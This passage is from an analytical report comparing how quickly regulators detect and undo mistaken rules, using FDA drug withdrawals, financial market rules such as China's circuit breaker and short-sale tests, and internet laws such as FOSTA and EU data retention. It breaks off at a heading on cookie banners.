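Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* that the median time to withdrawal of a cancer indication fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. At face value, the FDA and drug companies now correct these mistakes about three times as fast.

Short follow-up could account for much of that fall. If researchers group approvals by the year the FDA granted them and count withdrawals through 2024, the 2020 group can include only withdrawals that took about four years or less. Slower ones would not have happened yet.

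A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the FDA makes the same number of mistaken approvals every year and withdraws an equal share of them after one year, two years and so on up to 18. The true median time to withdrawal is nine and a half years. Researchers who look only at the last ten years of approvals will see only the withdrawals that have already happened. The median of those is four years, less than half the true figure, even though the FDA has not become any faster.

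There is some evidence that withdrawals have really become faster. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, covers approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up, and still finds that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. The long follow-up reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the 2013 approvals had several more years than the 2017 ones in which a slow withdrawal could appear.

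The number of withdrawals has also risen sharply. Of the 31 that Tibau, Cliff and colleagues counted, 24 came in the last five years of a programme more than thirty years old. The growth in cancer approvals after 2013 explains some of this rise, but short follow-up cannot. The FDA had also begun to review overdue approvals across the industry. Mezher (2021) reports in *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* that four companies gave up cancer indications within about three months during that review.

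The slowest withdrawals may still be to come. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, published in December 2025, covers 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020 and lists 23 as still unresolved. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 American cancer approvals awaiting confirmation had passed their trial deadlines. Any of these approvals that eventually fails will have taken a long time to withdraw. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* found that withdrawals take longer for some other diseases than for cancer.

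So withdrawals have probably become faster, but not necessarily three times as fast. A better test would follow each year's approvals for the same length of time, say five years, and compare how many of the failures had been withdrawn by then.

### What happens after a trial fails

The time from approval to withdrawal combines the detection lag and the decision lag. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) gives the dates needed to separate the two for five indications.

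| Drug and cancer | Months from approval to publication of the failed trial | Months from publication to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Atezolizumab, breast | 28 | 3 |
| Pembrolizumab, stomach | 8 | 37 |
| Atezolizumab, bladder | 21 | 36 |
| Nivolumab, liver | 24 | 22 |
| Nivolumab, small cell lung | 32 | withdrawn 4 months before publication |

The stomach cancer trial's bad results appeared within eight months of approval, sooner than those of any other trial, but the indication stayed approved for another three years. All five withdrawals came between December 2020 and September 2021, around the time of the FDA's industry-wide review. For the stomach and bladder cancer drugs, the review seems to have mattered more than the trial results, which had been public for years.

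The ASCO Post's *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn* describes a study by Catherine Hwang and colleagues of a slightly different group of four indications. The gap between a published failure and withdrawal varied by a similar amount, from 1 to 47 months.

Companies usually withdraw an indication themselves, after talking to the FDA. According to the medical news site the limbic, a study of 18 cancer indications whose trials had failed found that the FDA had itself revoked only one, for bevacizumab in breast cancer. In July 2021, six of the 18 were still on the drug's label or had won regular approval. Keeping an indication after a failed trial is not always a mistake, since a trial can miss its main goal and still leave some reason to think the drug helps. But relying on voluntary withdrawal gives a company with a profitable drug considerable say over when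 a mistake is corrected.

Doctors prescribed these drugs less even before the formal withdrawal. Parikh and colleagues found that the share of eligible patients starting a new treatment who received one of the five drugs in their table fell from 35.5% between approval and the failed trial to 15.7% between the failed trial and withdrawal. Hwang and colleagues also found that use fell significantly after the bad results appeared, perhaps because cancer specialists read the trials or because insurers stopped paying.

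Correction time can therefore overstate the damage, because much of the harm stopped before the FDA or the company acted. But 38.6% of eligible patients starting treatment still got pembrolizumab after the stomach cancer trial had failed. Cancer specialists follow trial results more closely than most people who buy medicine, so prescribing may fall more slowly elsewhere.

### Two slow withdrawals

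Makena was a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011. In March 2019 its maker announced that the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women had failed. Women who took the drug gave birth early about as often as women who took a placebo, and their babies were no healthier.

The FDA's outside advisers met that October and voted nine to seven for withdrawal. Some who voted against withdrawal doubted that the result applied to American women at higher risk, since most participants lived abroad. In October 2020 the agency's drug centre formally proposed to withdraw the approval. The company used its right to a hearing, which took place two years later. The advisers there voted fourteen to one for withdrawal, and the FDA's leaders ended the approval in April 2023.

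For Makena, the detection lag was about eight years and the decision lag about four. Two and a half of those four years came after the FDA's drug centre had concluded that the drug should be withdrawn.

Oral phenylephrine, a decongestant in many cold medicines, has taken far longer. In *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*, DePeau-Wilson traces the problem to a panel that judged the drug safe and effective in 1976. Seven of the studies the panel reviewed had shown a benefit, and the manufacturer had run six of them. Few people cared until 2005, when Congress moved a rival decongestant, pseudoephedrine, behind the pharmacy counter because people were using it to make methamphetamine. Companies put phenylephrine in their products instead, and customers began telling pharmacists that the new pills did not work.

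Two researchers at the University of Florida, Randy Hatton and Leslie Hendeles, pooled the old trials and found that the standard 10-milligram dose did not significantly clear the nose. In 2007 they petitioned the FDA to reconsider the dose and to stop sales for children under 12. The agency's advisers voted eleven to one that the dose might be effective, but asked for research on higher doses. Companies ran four trials, and the last two appeared in 2015. Even 40 milligrams worked no better than a placebo. Hatton and Hendeles petitioned again, this time for complete removal, and waited eight years for the advisers to meet.

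In September 2023 the advisers agreed unanimously that the drug did not work at the recommended dose. The FDA posted a proposed order to remove it on 8 November 2024. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the industry association objected that no new data since 2007 justified a change.

The process is unfinished. In July 2026, Richman's *Should DayQuil be legal?* called it "glacial". The FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine* says companies may keep selling the drug until the agency issues a final order. According to Citeline's *US Proposal To Remove Phenylephrine From OTC Monograph Could Stress-Test Streamlined Process*, that order would probably take effect a year after publication, which would add an effect lag.

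Counting the decision lag from the 2007 petition would be unfair, because the evidence was still in dispute and the FDA's advisers had rejected its main point. By 2015 there was much less room for doubt, and the FDA took nine years from then just to propose a correction.

The FDA moved much faster on phenylpropanolamine, another decongestant. In 2000 researchers at Yale linked it to strokes in women, and the agency soon asked companies to take it out of their products. Phenylephrine had caused very few serious side effects, so nobody hurried to remove it, even though about half of American households bought it in a single year and spent $1.8 billion. Each buyer lost a few dollars and stayed congested. Removing the drug would have cost its manufacturers a great deal, and the FDA mentioned the effect on industry in its briefing papers.

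### An authorisation that lasted 79 days

The FDA can also correct a mistake within weeks. In a declared emergency, it may issue an emergency use authorisation for an unapproved product, or for an unapproved use of an approved one, if it has reason to believe that the product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks. On 28 March 2020 the agency authorised hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. There was little evidence for this use, and within a month the agency was warning that the drug could cause dangerous heart rhythms.

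On 5 June the organisers of RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths among more than 4,600 hospital patients. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June. If good evidence first became public with that announcement, the detection lag was 69 days and the decision lag was 10.

Several things made this easier than withdrawing Makena. The pandemic supplied thousands of patients for a trial within weeks, and the FDA could revoke the authorisation without holding a hearing. The drug was cheap and long out of patent, so companies had little reason to fight for it. The authorisation covered only supplies from the national stockpile, for patients who could not join a trial. Revoking it did not stop doctors from prescribing hydroxychloroquine already on sale for other diseases.

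The quick correction does not show that the original decision was sensible. Patients took a drug that did not help them and could disturb their hearts, and any resulting deaths cannot be undone. But the weak decision did not last for years, because its legal form made it easy to revoke.

### Making approvals easier to withdraw

Congress tried to speed up the correction of mistaken accelerated approvals in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), part of that year's spending law. To shorten the detection lag, the act lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. Companies must also report on the trial's progress every six months instead of once a year.

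FDORA sets out a quicker withdrawal procedure to shorten the decision lag. The company still gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and a written appeal, and the public can comment. But the company can no longer insist on the kind of hearing that kept Makena on the market, and it can demand a meeting of outside advisers only if they have not already considered the matter.

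The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its final decision seven months later, in February 2024, compared with thirty months for Makena. The whole decision lag was much longer, because the FDA had warned doctors in July 2021 that patients taking the drug in the confirmatory trial were dying sooner. The agency and the company then spent two years on advice and negotiation before the procedure began. One case is too few to show how well the reform works, and the reform doesn't apply to phenylephrine, which never had an accelerated approval.

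The European Union puts more of the burden on the company. Its nearest equivalent, a conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year at a time, and the company must apply for renewal at least six months before the year ends. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then checks whether the benefits still outweigh the risks and whether the promised studies are on course, and the European Commission makes the final decision.

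Yearly renewal guarantees regular review but not quick withdrawal, because the authorisation stays valid while a renewal application is pending. Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, won conditional authorisation in 2014. In September 2023 the EMA's committee concluded that later studies had not confirmed its benefit and recommended against renewal. The company asked for a re-examination, and the committee reached the same conclusion. After patients' families and doctors argued for keeping the drug, the Commission sent the case back for further review. The committee advised against renewal twice more, and the Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025, eighteen months after the first recommendation.

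## How quickly do financial regulators undo rules that fail?

Financial regulators have undone some failed rules within days and left others in force for decades. Much of the difference comes from how soon a rule's effects become visible. Stock exchanges publish prices continuously, so the faults of a bad trading rule can be visible on the first day, but a bad rule on bank capital may look harmless until the next crisis.

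### Fast and slow feedback

Exchanges record the price and time of every trade, so anyone can compare the minutes before and after a trading halt. Because thousands of shares trade at once, researchers can also compare the shares a rule covers with similar ones it does not cover.

Bank capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before they reach depositors. Regulators set a minimum so that banks can survive a rare bad year. In ordinary years, a bank with too little capital still pays its depositors on time, and it often reports more profit per dollar of capital because it has less capital. A regulator who has cut the requirement too far may therefore see no sign of the mistake for ten years. Supervision, in which officials inspect a bank and press its managers to fix weaknesses, is even harder to judge from outside because the officials keep most of their findings confidential.

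### China's four-day circuit breaker

After share prices fell steeply in 2015, the China Securities Regulatory Commission designed a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that stops all trading when prices drop too far. It published a draft in September and announced in December that the rule would start on the first trading day of 2016, according to the CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of major Chinese shares, fell 5% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%.

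Both happened on the first day, 4 January. HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) records that the halt began at 13:12 and trading resumed at 13:27. Seven minutes later, the index had fallen 7%. Before the market opened the next morning, the commission defended the rule in a statement, which Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016) printed in full. It said the rule had helped investors cool off and the market needed time to adapt. On 7 January, HKEX reported, the market closed for the day at 09:58, less than half an hour after it opened. The commission decided that evening to suspend the rule, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Notice Of Suspending Implementation Of Circuit Breaker Mechanism For Index* (2016) dates the suspension from 8 January.

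The correction took four days. If the first afternoon was enough evidence that the rule had failed, the detection lag was under an hour and the decision lag was three days. If one bad day could have been chance, the detection lag was three days and the decision lag was less than a day. The effect lag was one night either way. The commission only had to approve a suspension by the exchanges, whereas an American agency faces legal limits on how it may repeal a rule.

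The commission conceded in a question-and-answer statement that the rule had a "magnet effect". Some investors had sold early because a halt was near, and their selling brought the halt closer. *Kina lemper på handels restriktioner for aktier* (Langer, 2016) reproduces the statement in rough translation.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain this with a model of two investors, one more optimistic than the other. The optimist borrows money to hold extra shares, which is fairly safe as long as he can sell some when bad news arrives. Once the market closes he can't sell, and a further fall in value could leave him unable to repay, so he has to sell the extra shares before the closure. The only buyer is the pessimist, so the price must drop to what the pessimist will pay. The optimist foresees this and starts selling while the price is still above the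 threshold. The effect is negligible far from the threshold but generally grows as the price gets closer.

China's thresholds made the problem worse. When trading resumed after the first halt, the index was about two percentage points from a closure that would keep everyone from trading until the next day. The American thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), analysts said the Chinese levels were too low and too close together.

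There is some evidence for the magnet effect outside China. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a study of American stock-index futures from 2013 to 2020, which found that prices swung more as the market neared a threshold, with the swings growing fastest at the end. Big falls are turbulent even without a threshold, so it is hard to say how much the threshold added. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found the opposite for limits on individual Chinese shares, with investors becoming calmer near the limit. The evidence against China's particular thresholds is therefore stronger than the evidence against trading halts in general. The commission maintained that the breaker was not the main cause of the slump.

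The commission could also have found the fault before the rule began. The forecasting firm IHS Global Insight calculated that the rule would have halted trading 20 times in the last quarter of 2015, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *World could face months of Chinese market aftershocks* (2016). Chen and his co-authors warn that such a count tends to be too low, because the old prices come from a market where nobody was rushing to sell before a halt.

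### Trading pauses after the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the prices of many American shares collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is now called the flash crash. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trip, and no rule required every exchange to stop trading a single share when its price became implausible. The rules restricted trading too little, and the evidence was public the same afternoon.

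The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took 35 days to act. On 10 June it approved a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Exchanges could start the next day. The rule was a pilot due to end on 10 December unless the SEC extended it. In September the SEC widened it to about a thousand large companies and some funds.

This kind of pause starts only after the price has jumped, so some bad trades go through first. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving price band. The band is centred on the average price of the previous five minutes and extends 5% either way for the more heavily traded shares, according to the Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility*. If the price stays at the edge of the band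 for 15 seconds, trading pauses. The SEC approved the replacement as another pilot in May 2012, and it began on 8 April 2013.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes several faults that the pilot exposed. When a share opened without any trades, the system centred its band on a poor estimate of the price and caused needless pauses. An amendment changed the estimate, and the number of pauses dropped significantly. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, some securities paused, reopened at inaccurate prices and paused again. Exchanges must now wait for an auction on the share's main exchange before they resume trading.

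That second repair took effect in November 2017, 27 months after the fault became obvious. The detection lag was again a matter of hours, but the decision and effect lags together were more than twenty times as long as in 2010, partly because the exchanges had to redesign their auctions together. There was probably also less pressure, since the first rule had followed a famous crash and the second repaired a mechanism that few people outside the industry had heard of.

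The SEC made the bands permanent in April 2019, after extending the pilot six times. Its economists had found, by some methods, that the bands reduced extreme short-lived swings more than the old pauses did. Another study found more pauses and cancelled trades in less liquid securities, though it covered the period before the repair to the opening estimate. The exchanges also wanted narrower bands in the first 15 minutes of trading. By their own figures, this could quadruple the number of times ordinary shares hit a limit, but they expected traders to adapt. The SEC allowed the change on the understanding that the exchanges would publish an analysis of its effects, along with quarterly and annual reports on the whole system.

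### A rule tested on a third of the market

In a short sale, a trader borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. In 1938 the SEC allowed short sales only when a share's latest price change had been upward. It hoped to stop speculators from driving a price down by selling heavily at each lower level. The rule, known as a price test, stayed in force for 69 years.

By 1999 the SEC was asking whether markets still needed its rule limiting the prices at which traders could sell shares short. The SEC (2004) ordered a pilot to test how short selling would affect share prices and trading without the rule. It took an index of the 3,000 largest American companies, ranked those on each exchange by trading volume and picked every third one. From 2 May 2005 traders could sell these shares short at any price, while the old rule still applied to the others. People usually call this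 a randomised experiment, and picking every third company does work much like drawing lots. The two groups were alike at the start, so later differences between them probably came from the rule.

The differences were small. SEC staff found more short selling in the pilot shares but no significant difference in how much prices moved from day to day. The pilot shares returned about a quarter of a percentage point less on the first day, but returns over six months were similar. The only result in the rule's favour was some evidence that it reduced price swings within the day for smaller companies. Four teams of outside researchers also studied the pilot, using short-sale records that the exchanges published.

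The staff released a draft of their findings in September 2006. The SEC proposed repeal in December and issued the final rule on 28 June 2007, so the decision lag was a little over nine months. The effect lag was eight days, because traders could sell freely from 6 July. The detection lag is unknown, since nobody can say when in those 69 years the rule began to do more harm than good. The draft came 26 months after the pilot order, but the SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007) reports that only one of 27 commenters disputed the economic evidence.

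Some commenters saw limits to what the pilot could show. The New York Stock Exchange pointed out that no sharp market fall had occurred during the pilot, so nobody knew how unrestricted short selling would affect one. The American Stock Exchange, citing SEC staff, said manipulators might have behaved well because they knew officials were watching.

A pilot like this works best when a rule applies separately to many similar things, the results arrive soon, and the regulator can restore the old rule without lasting damage. Shares meet these conditions unusually well, but traders who sell short in one group of shares may change what they do in the other, which makes the comparison less reliable.

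### Was the return of the price test a correction?

The financial crisis began within months of the repeal. Share prices fell sharply, and many people blamed the SEC for removing the price test. In *Amendments to Regulation SHO*, the SEC said it was "not aware of specific empirical evidence" that the repeal had made prices more volatile, and noted that volatility had risen in countries that still had such tests. It nevertheless proposed new restrictions in April 2009, received more than 4,300 different comment letters, and adopted a new price test on 24 February 2010.

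The new version, Rule 201, is much narrower than the 1938 rule. It applies only when a stock has fallen at least 10% below the previous day's close. For the rest of that day and the next, short sellers must sell above the highest price any buyer is offering, so that people who own the stock can sell first. SEC staff estimated that the rule would affect about 4% of stocks on an average day.

Commissioners Kathleen Casey and Troy Paredes voted against the rule. They complained that the staff had compared it with other possible restrictions but not with having no restriction at all, according to WilmerHale's *The Return of a Short Sale Price Test*. One of them would have preferred another pilot. Even a commissioner who voted for the rule described the research as mixed, according to a statement published by the SEC.

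The evidence from 2010 suggests that the SEC brought the rule back in response to public pressure. It argued mainly that the rule would restore investors' confidence, and it declined to test this with a pilot even though its previous pilot had been informative.

Later research is more favorable to the rule. *Are Short-selling Restrictions Effective?* (Ruchti, Barardehi and colleagues, 2023) compared shares that had just fallen past the 10% mark with shares that had almost reached it in the same hour. Past the mark, short selling was 8% lower and the day's return was 0.35 percentage points higher. The difference did not disappear when the restriction ended, though a higher price is not necessarily a more accurate one. Ruchti and colleagues also conclude that the rule reduces volatility and makes trading easier.

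The New York Stock Exchange may therefore have been right about the gap in the pilot. The old test did little good on ordinary days, but a narrow test seems to help during a steep fall. If so, the SEC corrected part of its 2007 decision about thirteen years before there was good evidence for doing so. The effect lag was another year, because Rule 201 became fully effective only on 28 February 2011, according to the Cato Institute's *Everything Old New Again*.

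### A ban that regulators tried again

In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC went much further and banned short sales of financial companies' shares altogether. The ban began on 19 September, eventually covered about 1,000 stocks (Congressional Research Service, 2010), and expired on 8 October.

Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, compared shares covered by the short-selling ban with similar ones that traders could still sell short. Short selling of large companies' shares fell by about 77%. Trading became considerably more expensive and less orderly for all but the smallest companies. The ban did not appear to raise share prices, though its effect on them was hard to isolate because the government announced plans to rescue the banks at the same time.

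Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, avoided this problem by studying 30 countries, whose bans began and ended on different dates. They too found that the bans made shares harder to trade, and that prices took longer to reflect bad news. The bans did not support prices, except possibly those of American financial companies.

The American ban did harm for less than three weeks, but the SEC did not end it because of this evidence, most of which came later. Its expiry date ended it. Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC during the ban, said at the end of 2008 that the costs seemed to outweigh the benefits and that he would not do it again. Other regulators were free to draw a different lesson, since an expiry date lets officials drop a measure without deciding whether it worked. (The legal scholars Roberta Romano and John Coffee disagree about whether financial laws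 in general should have one.)

When the pandemic hit markets in March 2020, Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain banned short selling again. They argued, as regulators had in 2008, that short sellers were making the falls worse. A month later, Alderighi and Gurrola-Perez (2020) reviewed the research in *What does academic research say about short-selling bans?* and found almost unanimous agreement that bans disrupt markets. They worked for the World Federation of Exchanges, whose members earn money from trading, but their conclusion matches the academic studies. The six countries let their bans end on 18 May.

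Some regulators had taken the evidence into account. The United States imposed no ban in 2020, and FOW's *Do short-selling bans work?* reports that the new bans were on a far smaller scale than the earlier ones, which more than 30 countries had imposed at some point. A regulator could also argue that a collapsing share price might frighten a bank's depositors, and that avoiding a run is worth two months of expensive trading. The studies don't rule that out, but they give little reason to expect a ban to hold the share price up.

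### The 2018 easing and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required stricter oversight of every American bank with at least $50 billion in assets. Many people thought this was too heavy a burden for mid-sized banks. In May 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide what to require of banks with between $100 billion and that amount. The Fed relaxed its own rules in October 2019.

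Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, tripled in size over the next two years, from $71 billion to $211 billion. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day and were trying to take out another $100 billion when the authorities closed the bank on 10 March. Officials first estimated that the failure would cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion.

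Seven weeks later, the Fed published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers first, then the Fed's own supervisors, who had 31 unresolved findings against the bank but had not forced it to act. It also concluded that the easing and the accompanying shift toward gentler supervision had made effective oversight harder. Under the earlier rules, the bank's cash and easily sold assets would have fallen short of the requirement by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023. The new rules also had long transition periods, so the bank's first Fed stress test, a check on whether it could survive a severe downturn, was not due until 2024.

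Randal Quarles, who had overseen the easing as Barr's predecessor, denied that it caused the failure. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that Barr's review was rushed and was the work of a single board member. There are good reasons to doubt that the old rules would have saved the bank. They required enough liquid assets to cover a month of moderate withdrawals. The bank was 9% short of that, but closing the gap would have helped little when customers wanted most of their money within two days. The Fed's 2022 stress test assumed that interest rates would stay low, so the bank might well have passed it.

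The better argument against the easing is that managers who expected tougher tests and more insistent supervisors might have bought fewer long-term bonds in 2021, before the run. That is plausible, but it is impossible to tell from one failed bank what its managers would have done under other rules. The Fed could not have settled the question in advance with a pilot either. There were too few banks of this size to compare, a failure might have taken decades to appear, and a run on one bank can spread to others.

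If the easing was an error, its detection lag was about three and a half years, from the Fed's rule to the review. Regulators proposed stricter capital requirements for banks above $100 billion in July 2023, but the industry fought the plan. In September 2024, eighteen months after the failure, the Fed still had no final rule, and Barr said he would exempt most mid-sized banks from all of the plan except a requirement to count unrealised losses on some of their bonds.

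## How have mistaken internet rules been found and removed?

Governments have usually removed mistaken internet rules because an election brought in people who disliked them or a court found them unlawful, and seldom because anyone had measured their effects. Without such an election or ruling, rules that hardly anyone defends have stayed in force for years.

The table gives the three lags for five cases. The dates when good evidence of a mistake became public are debatable. The net neutrality row has no lags because nobody has established which decision was the mistake.

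| Rule | Who removed it | Detection lag | Decision lag | Effect lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German web-blocking law | Parliament, after a new government declined to use it | 13 months | 8 months | 4 weeks |
| EU Data Retention Directive | The EU's Court of Justice | None, because the faults were in the text | 6 years 7 months | None for the directive, years for some national laws |
| FOSTA (United States) | Nobody | 3 years 2 months | Nearly 5 years by March 2026, and unfinished | Not begun |
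| EU cookie consent | Nobody | 5 years 8 months | Nearly 9 years by November 2025, and unfinished | Not begun |
| US net neutrality rules | The regulator once, a court once | – | – | – |

### A blocking law that nobody used

On 18 June 2009, Germany's parliament passed a law to block websites carrying child abuse images (Matzneller, 2011, *CDU/CSU and FDP Coalition Overturns Access Obstruction Act*). The federal police would list sites they could not get taken down in reasonable time, and internet providers would block those sites. Critics such as the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, called blocking "ineffective, counterproductive" and the beginning of censorship (DW, 2011, *Erase not block*). A block leaves the images online, and users can get around it.

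A new coalition took office that autumn and chose to try removing the images instead of blocking access to them. EDRi's *German Internet blocking law to be withdrawn* (2011) describes a one-year trial of this approach. The law came into force on 23 February 2010, but the interior ministry issued a decree against applying it, and the police never sent providers a list. In October 2010 the police began alerting hotlines abroad as well as foreign police forces, and removals became much quicker. The government's repeal bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Aufhebung von Sperrregelungen bei der Bekämpfung von Kinderpornographie* (Bundestag, 2011), reports that about 98% of the material hosted abroad was gone within four weeks.

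The coalition agreed on 5 April 2011 to repeal the law. Parliament voted for the repeal on 1 December, according to *Bundestag Adopts Act Abolishing Access Obstruction Act* (Matzneller, 2012), and the law lapsed at the end of the month.

The formal correction took 22 months, but no provider ever blocked a site under the law, so the mistake did almost no harm. The ministry set the law aside before parliament repealed it, much as American doctors cut back on failed cancer drugs before anyone withdrew them. The drawback is that a ministry overrode parliament, and another ministry could do the same to a good law.

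The trial showed that removal worked well in 2010 and 2011, but not that it would continue to. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, asked the government to report by the end of 2012 on whether removal was still working. The government refused, saying the police and the hotlines had already promised to evaluate their work together. The repeal also deleted the original law's review clause, so nobody had a legal duty to tell parliament if removals slowed down again.

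### How a court struck down data retention

The Data Retention Directive of March 2006 required every EU member state to make phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said or wrote. Companies had to store these records for six months to two years so that police could use them to investigate serious crimes.

Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, sued in August 2006, a year before member states had to apply the directive. An Irish court eventually referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which declared the directive invalid on 8 April 2014.

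The judges applied the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A measure that limits a Charter right must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, serve a legitimate aim, be able to achieve that aim and go no further than necessary. Because the directive affected almost everyone in Europe, the court required it to be strictly necessary.

The directive passed the earlier parts of the test because companies kept no content and the records could help to solve serious crimes. But it covered people with no link to any crime, and made no exception for people such as lawyers, who have a duty of confidentiality. It set no clear limits on which officials could see the records and did not require them to get approval from a judge or independent body first. It also gave no objective criteria for setting the retention period between six months and two years.

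Asking whether a narrower rule would have been enough is close to asking whether the directive was a regulatory error. But the judges found the faults by reading the directive, not by counting the crimes it helped solve or the people who stopped phoning a counsellor because someone was keeping a record of their calls. Anyone could have found the same faults in 2006. Almost all of the delay was decision lag, because a court has to wait for someone to sue and for the case to move up through the courts.

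The judgment ended the duty to have data retention laws but left the national laws in place. In March 2010, Germany's constitutional court had already declared the main provisions of the German law void from the start, according to a Bundesrat paper (2011). Austria's constitutional court struck down the Austrian law in June 2014, but the British Parliament passed a replacement for its law in less than a week that July. In December 2016, the EU court ruled that member states may not order general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, yet Ireland still had such a law in April 2022, when the court ruled against it too. The effect lag in Ireland, where the case began, was therefore at least eight years.

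Many police forces and governments never accepted that data retention was a mistake. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice found that the Data Retention Directive was broader than EU law allowed, which does not establish that it did more harm than good. The court has since moved some way towards the position of those police forces and governments by allowing general retention during a serious threat to national security.

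### FOSTA, which both sides call a failure

A court can do little about a law that is harmful but valid. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, became law in the United States on 11 April 2018. It narrowed Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post, so that trafficking victims and state prosecutors could pursue sites that had helped traffickers. It also created a federal crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people or if its operator recklessly disregards the fact that it contributes to trafficking.

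Prosecutors have rarely used the new crime. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that they had charged the aggravated offence once by March 2021. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) also mentions a 2019 case in which the judge acquitted a defendant of the basic offence. No victim had won damages under the new provision. Justice Department officials said prosecutors had rarely used the law because it was new and they were already succeeding with racketeering and money-laundering charges. This rare use does no harm in itself, but it suggests that the law added little to what prosecutors could already do.

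The side effects came from companies' fear of liability. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its American personals section two days after the Senate passed the bill and almost three weeks before it became law. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) concludes that the law's practical effects have far exceeded its use in court. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026) cites a survey of 98 sex workers in which 73% felt less economically secure after the big advertising sites closed, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The survey's researchers recruited through social media and activist networks, so the people worst affected may have been more likely to answer.

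Some of this harm came from the federal seizure of Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. Prosecutors had used older laws against the site, although Shah attributes its closure to FOSTA. GAO says nobody can trace the later changes in the market to one event or the other. Many sites moved overseas, and according to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau became significantly less able to find victims and traffickers. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but foreign sites may ignore them.

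*More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (Goldman, 2022) describes a study by Helen Zeng, Brett Danaher and Michael Smith, who found that the number of advertisements had recovered, mostly on offshore sites. They also found no effect on violence against women, which counts against the critics' most serious charge.

The best evidence for FOSTA comes from *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a later draft by some of the same researchers (Zeng, Chen and colleagues). They reasoned that if fewer minors were on sale, buyers would have to pay more for the youngest people still advertised. In buyers' reviews, prices for the youngest group rose by 7% to 17% relative to older groups. The review sites don't list anyone as under 18, so the researchers had to infer who might be a minor from buyers' impressions of age. The seizure of Backpage could also explain the price rise.

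Even FOSTA's leading supporters are disappointed. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA* says that the law has not achieved its purpose, and that the center knows of only one company that victims have successfully sued under it. The center blames a clause that courts read as requiring victims to show that a website itself committed a crime. It wants Congress to repeal Section 230 or reform it radically.

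So FOSTA fails by its supporters' own standard, which makes it a stronger candidate for a regulatory mistake than most disputed laws. Critics and supporters agree that it failed but not on a remedy, because critics think it restricts too much and supporters think it restricts too little. Free-speech campaigners challenged the law in 2018, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2023 after interpreting it narrowly.

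Congress hasn't corrected it either. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* notes that the GAO report attracted little attention there. Reason (2024) reports that members reintroduced a bill to study FOSTA's effects, as a first step towards repeal. Representative Patronis's bill, *To repeal section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would instead remove the whole shield. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, senators showed almost no agreement on changing Section 230 (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

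### Cookie banners and small losses

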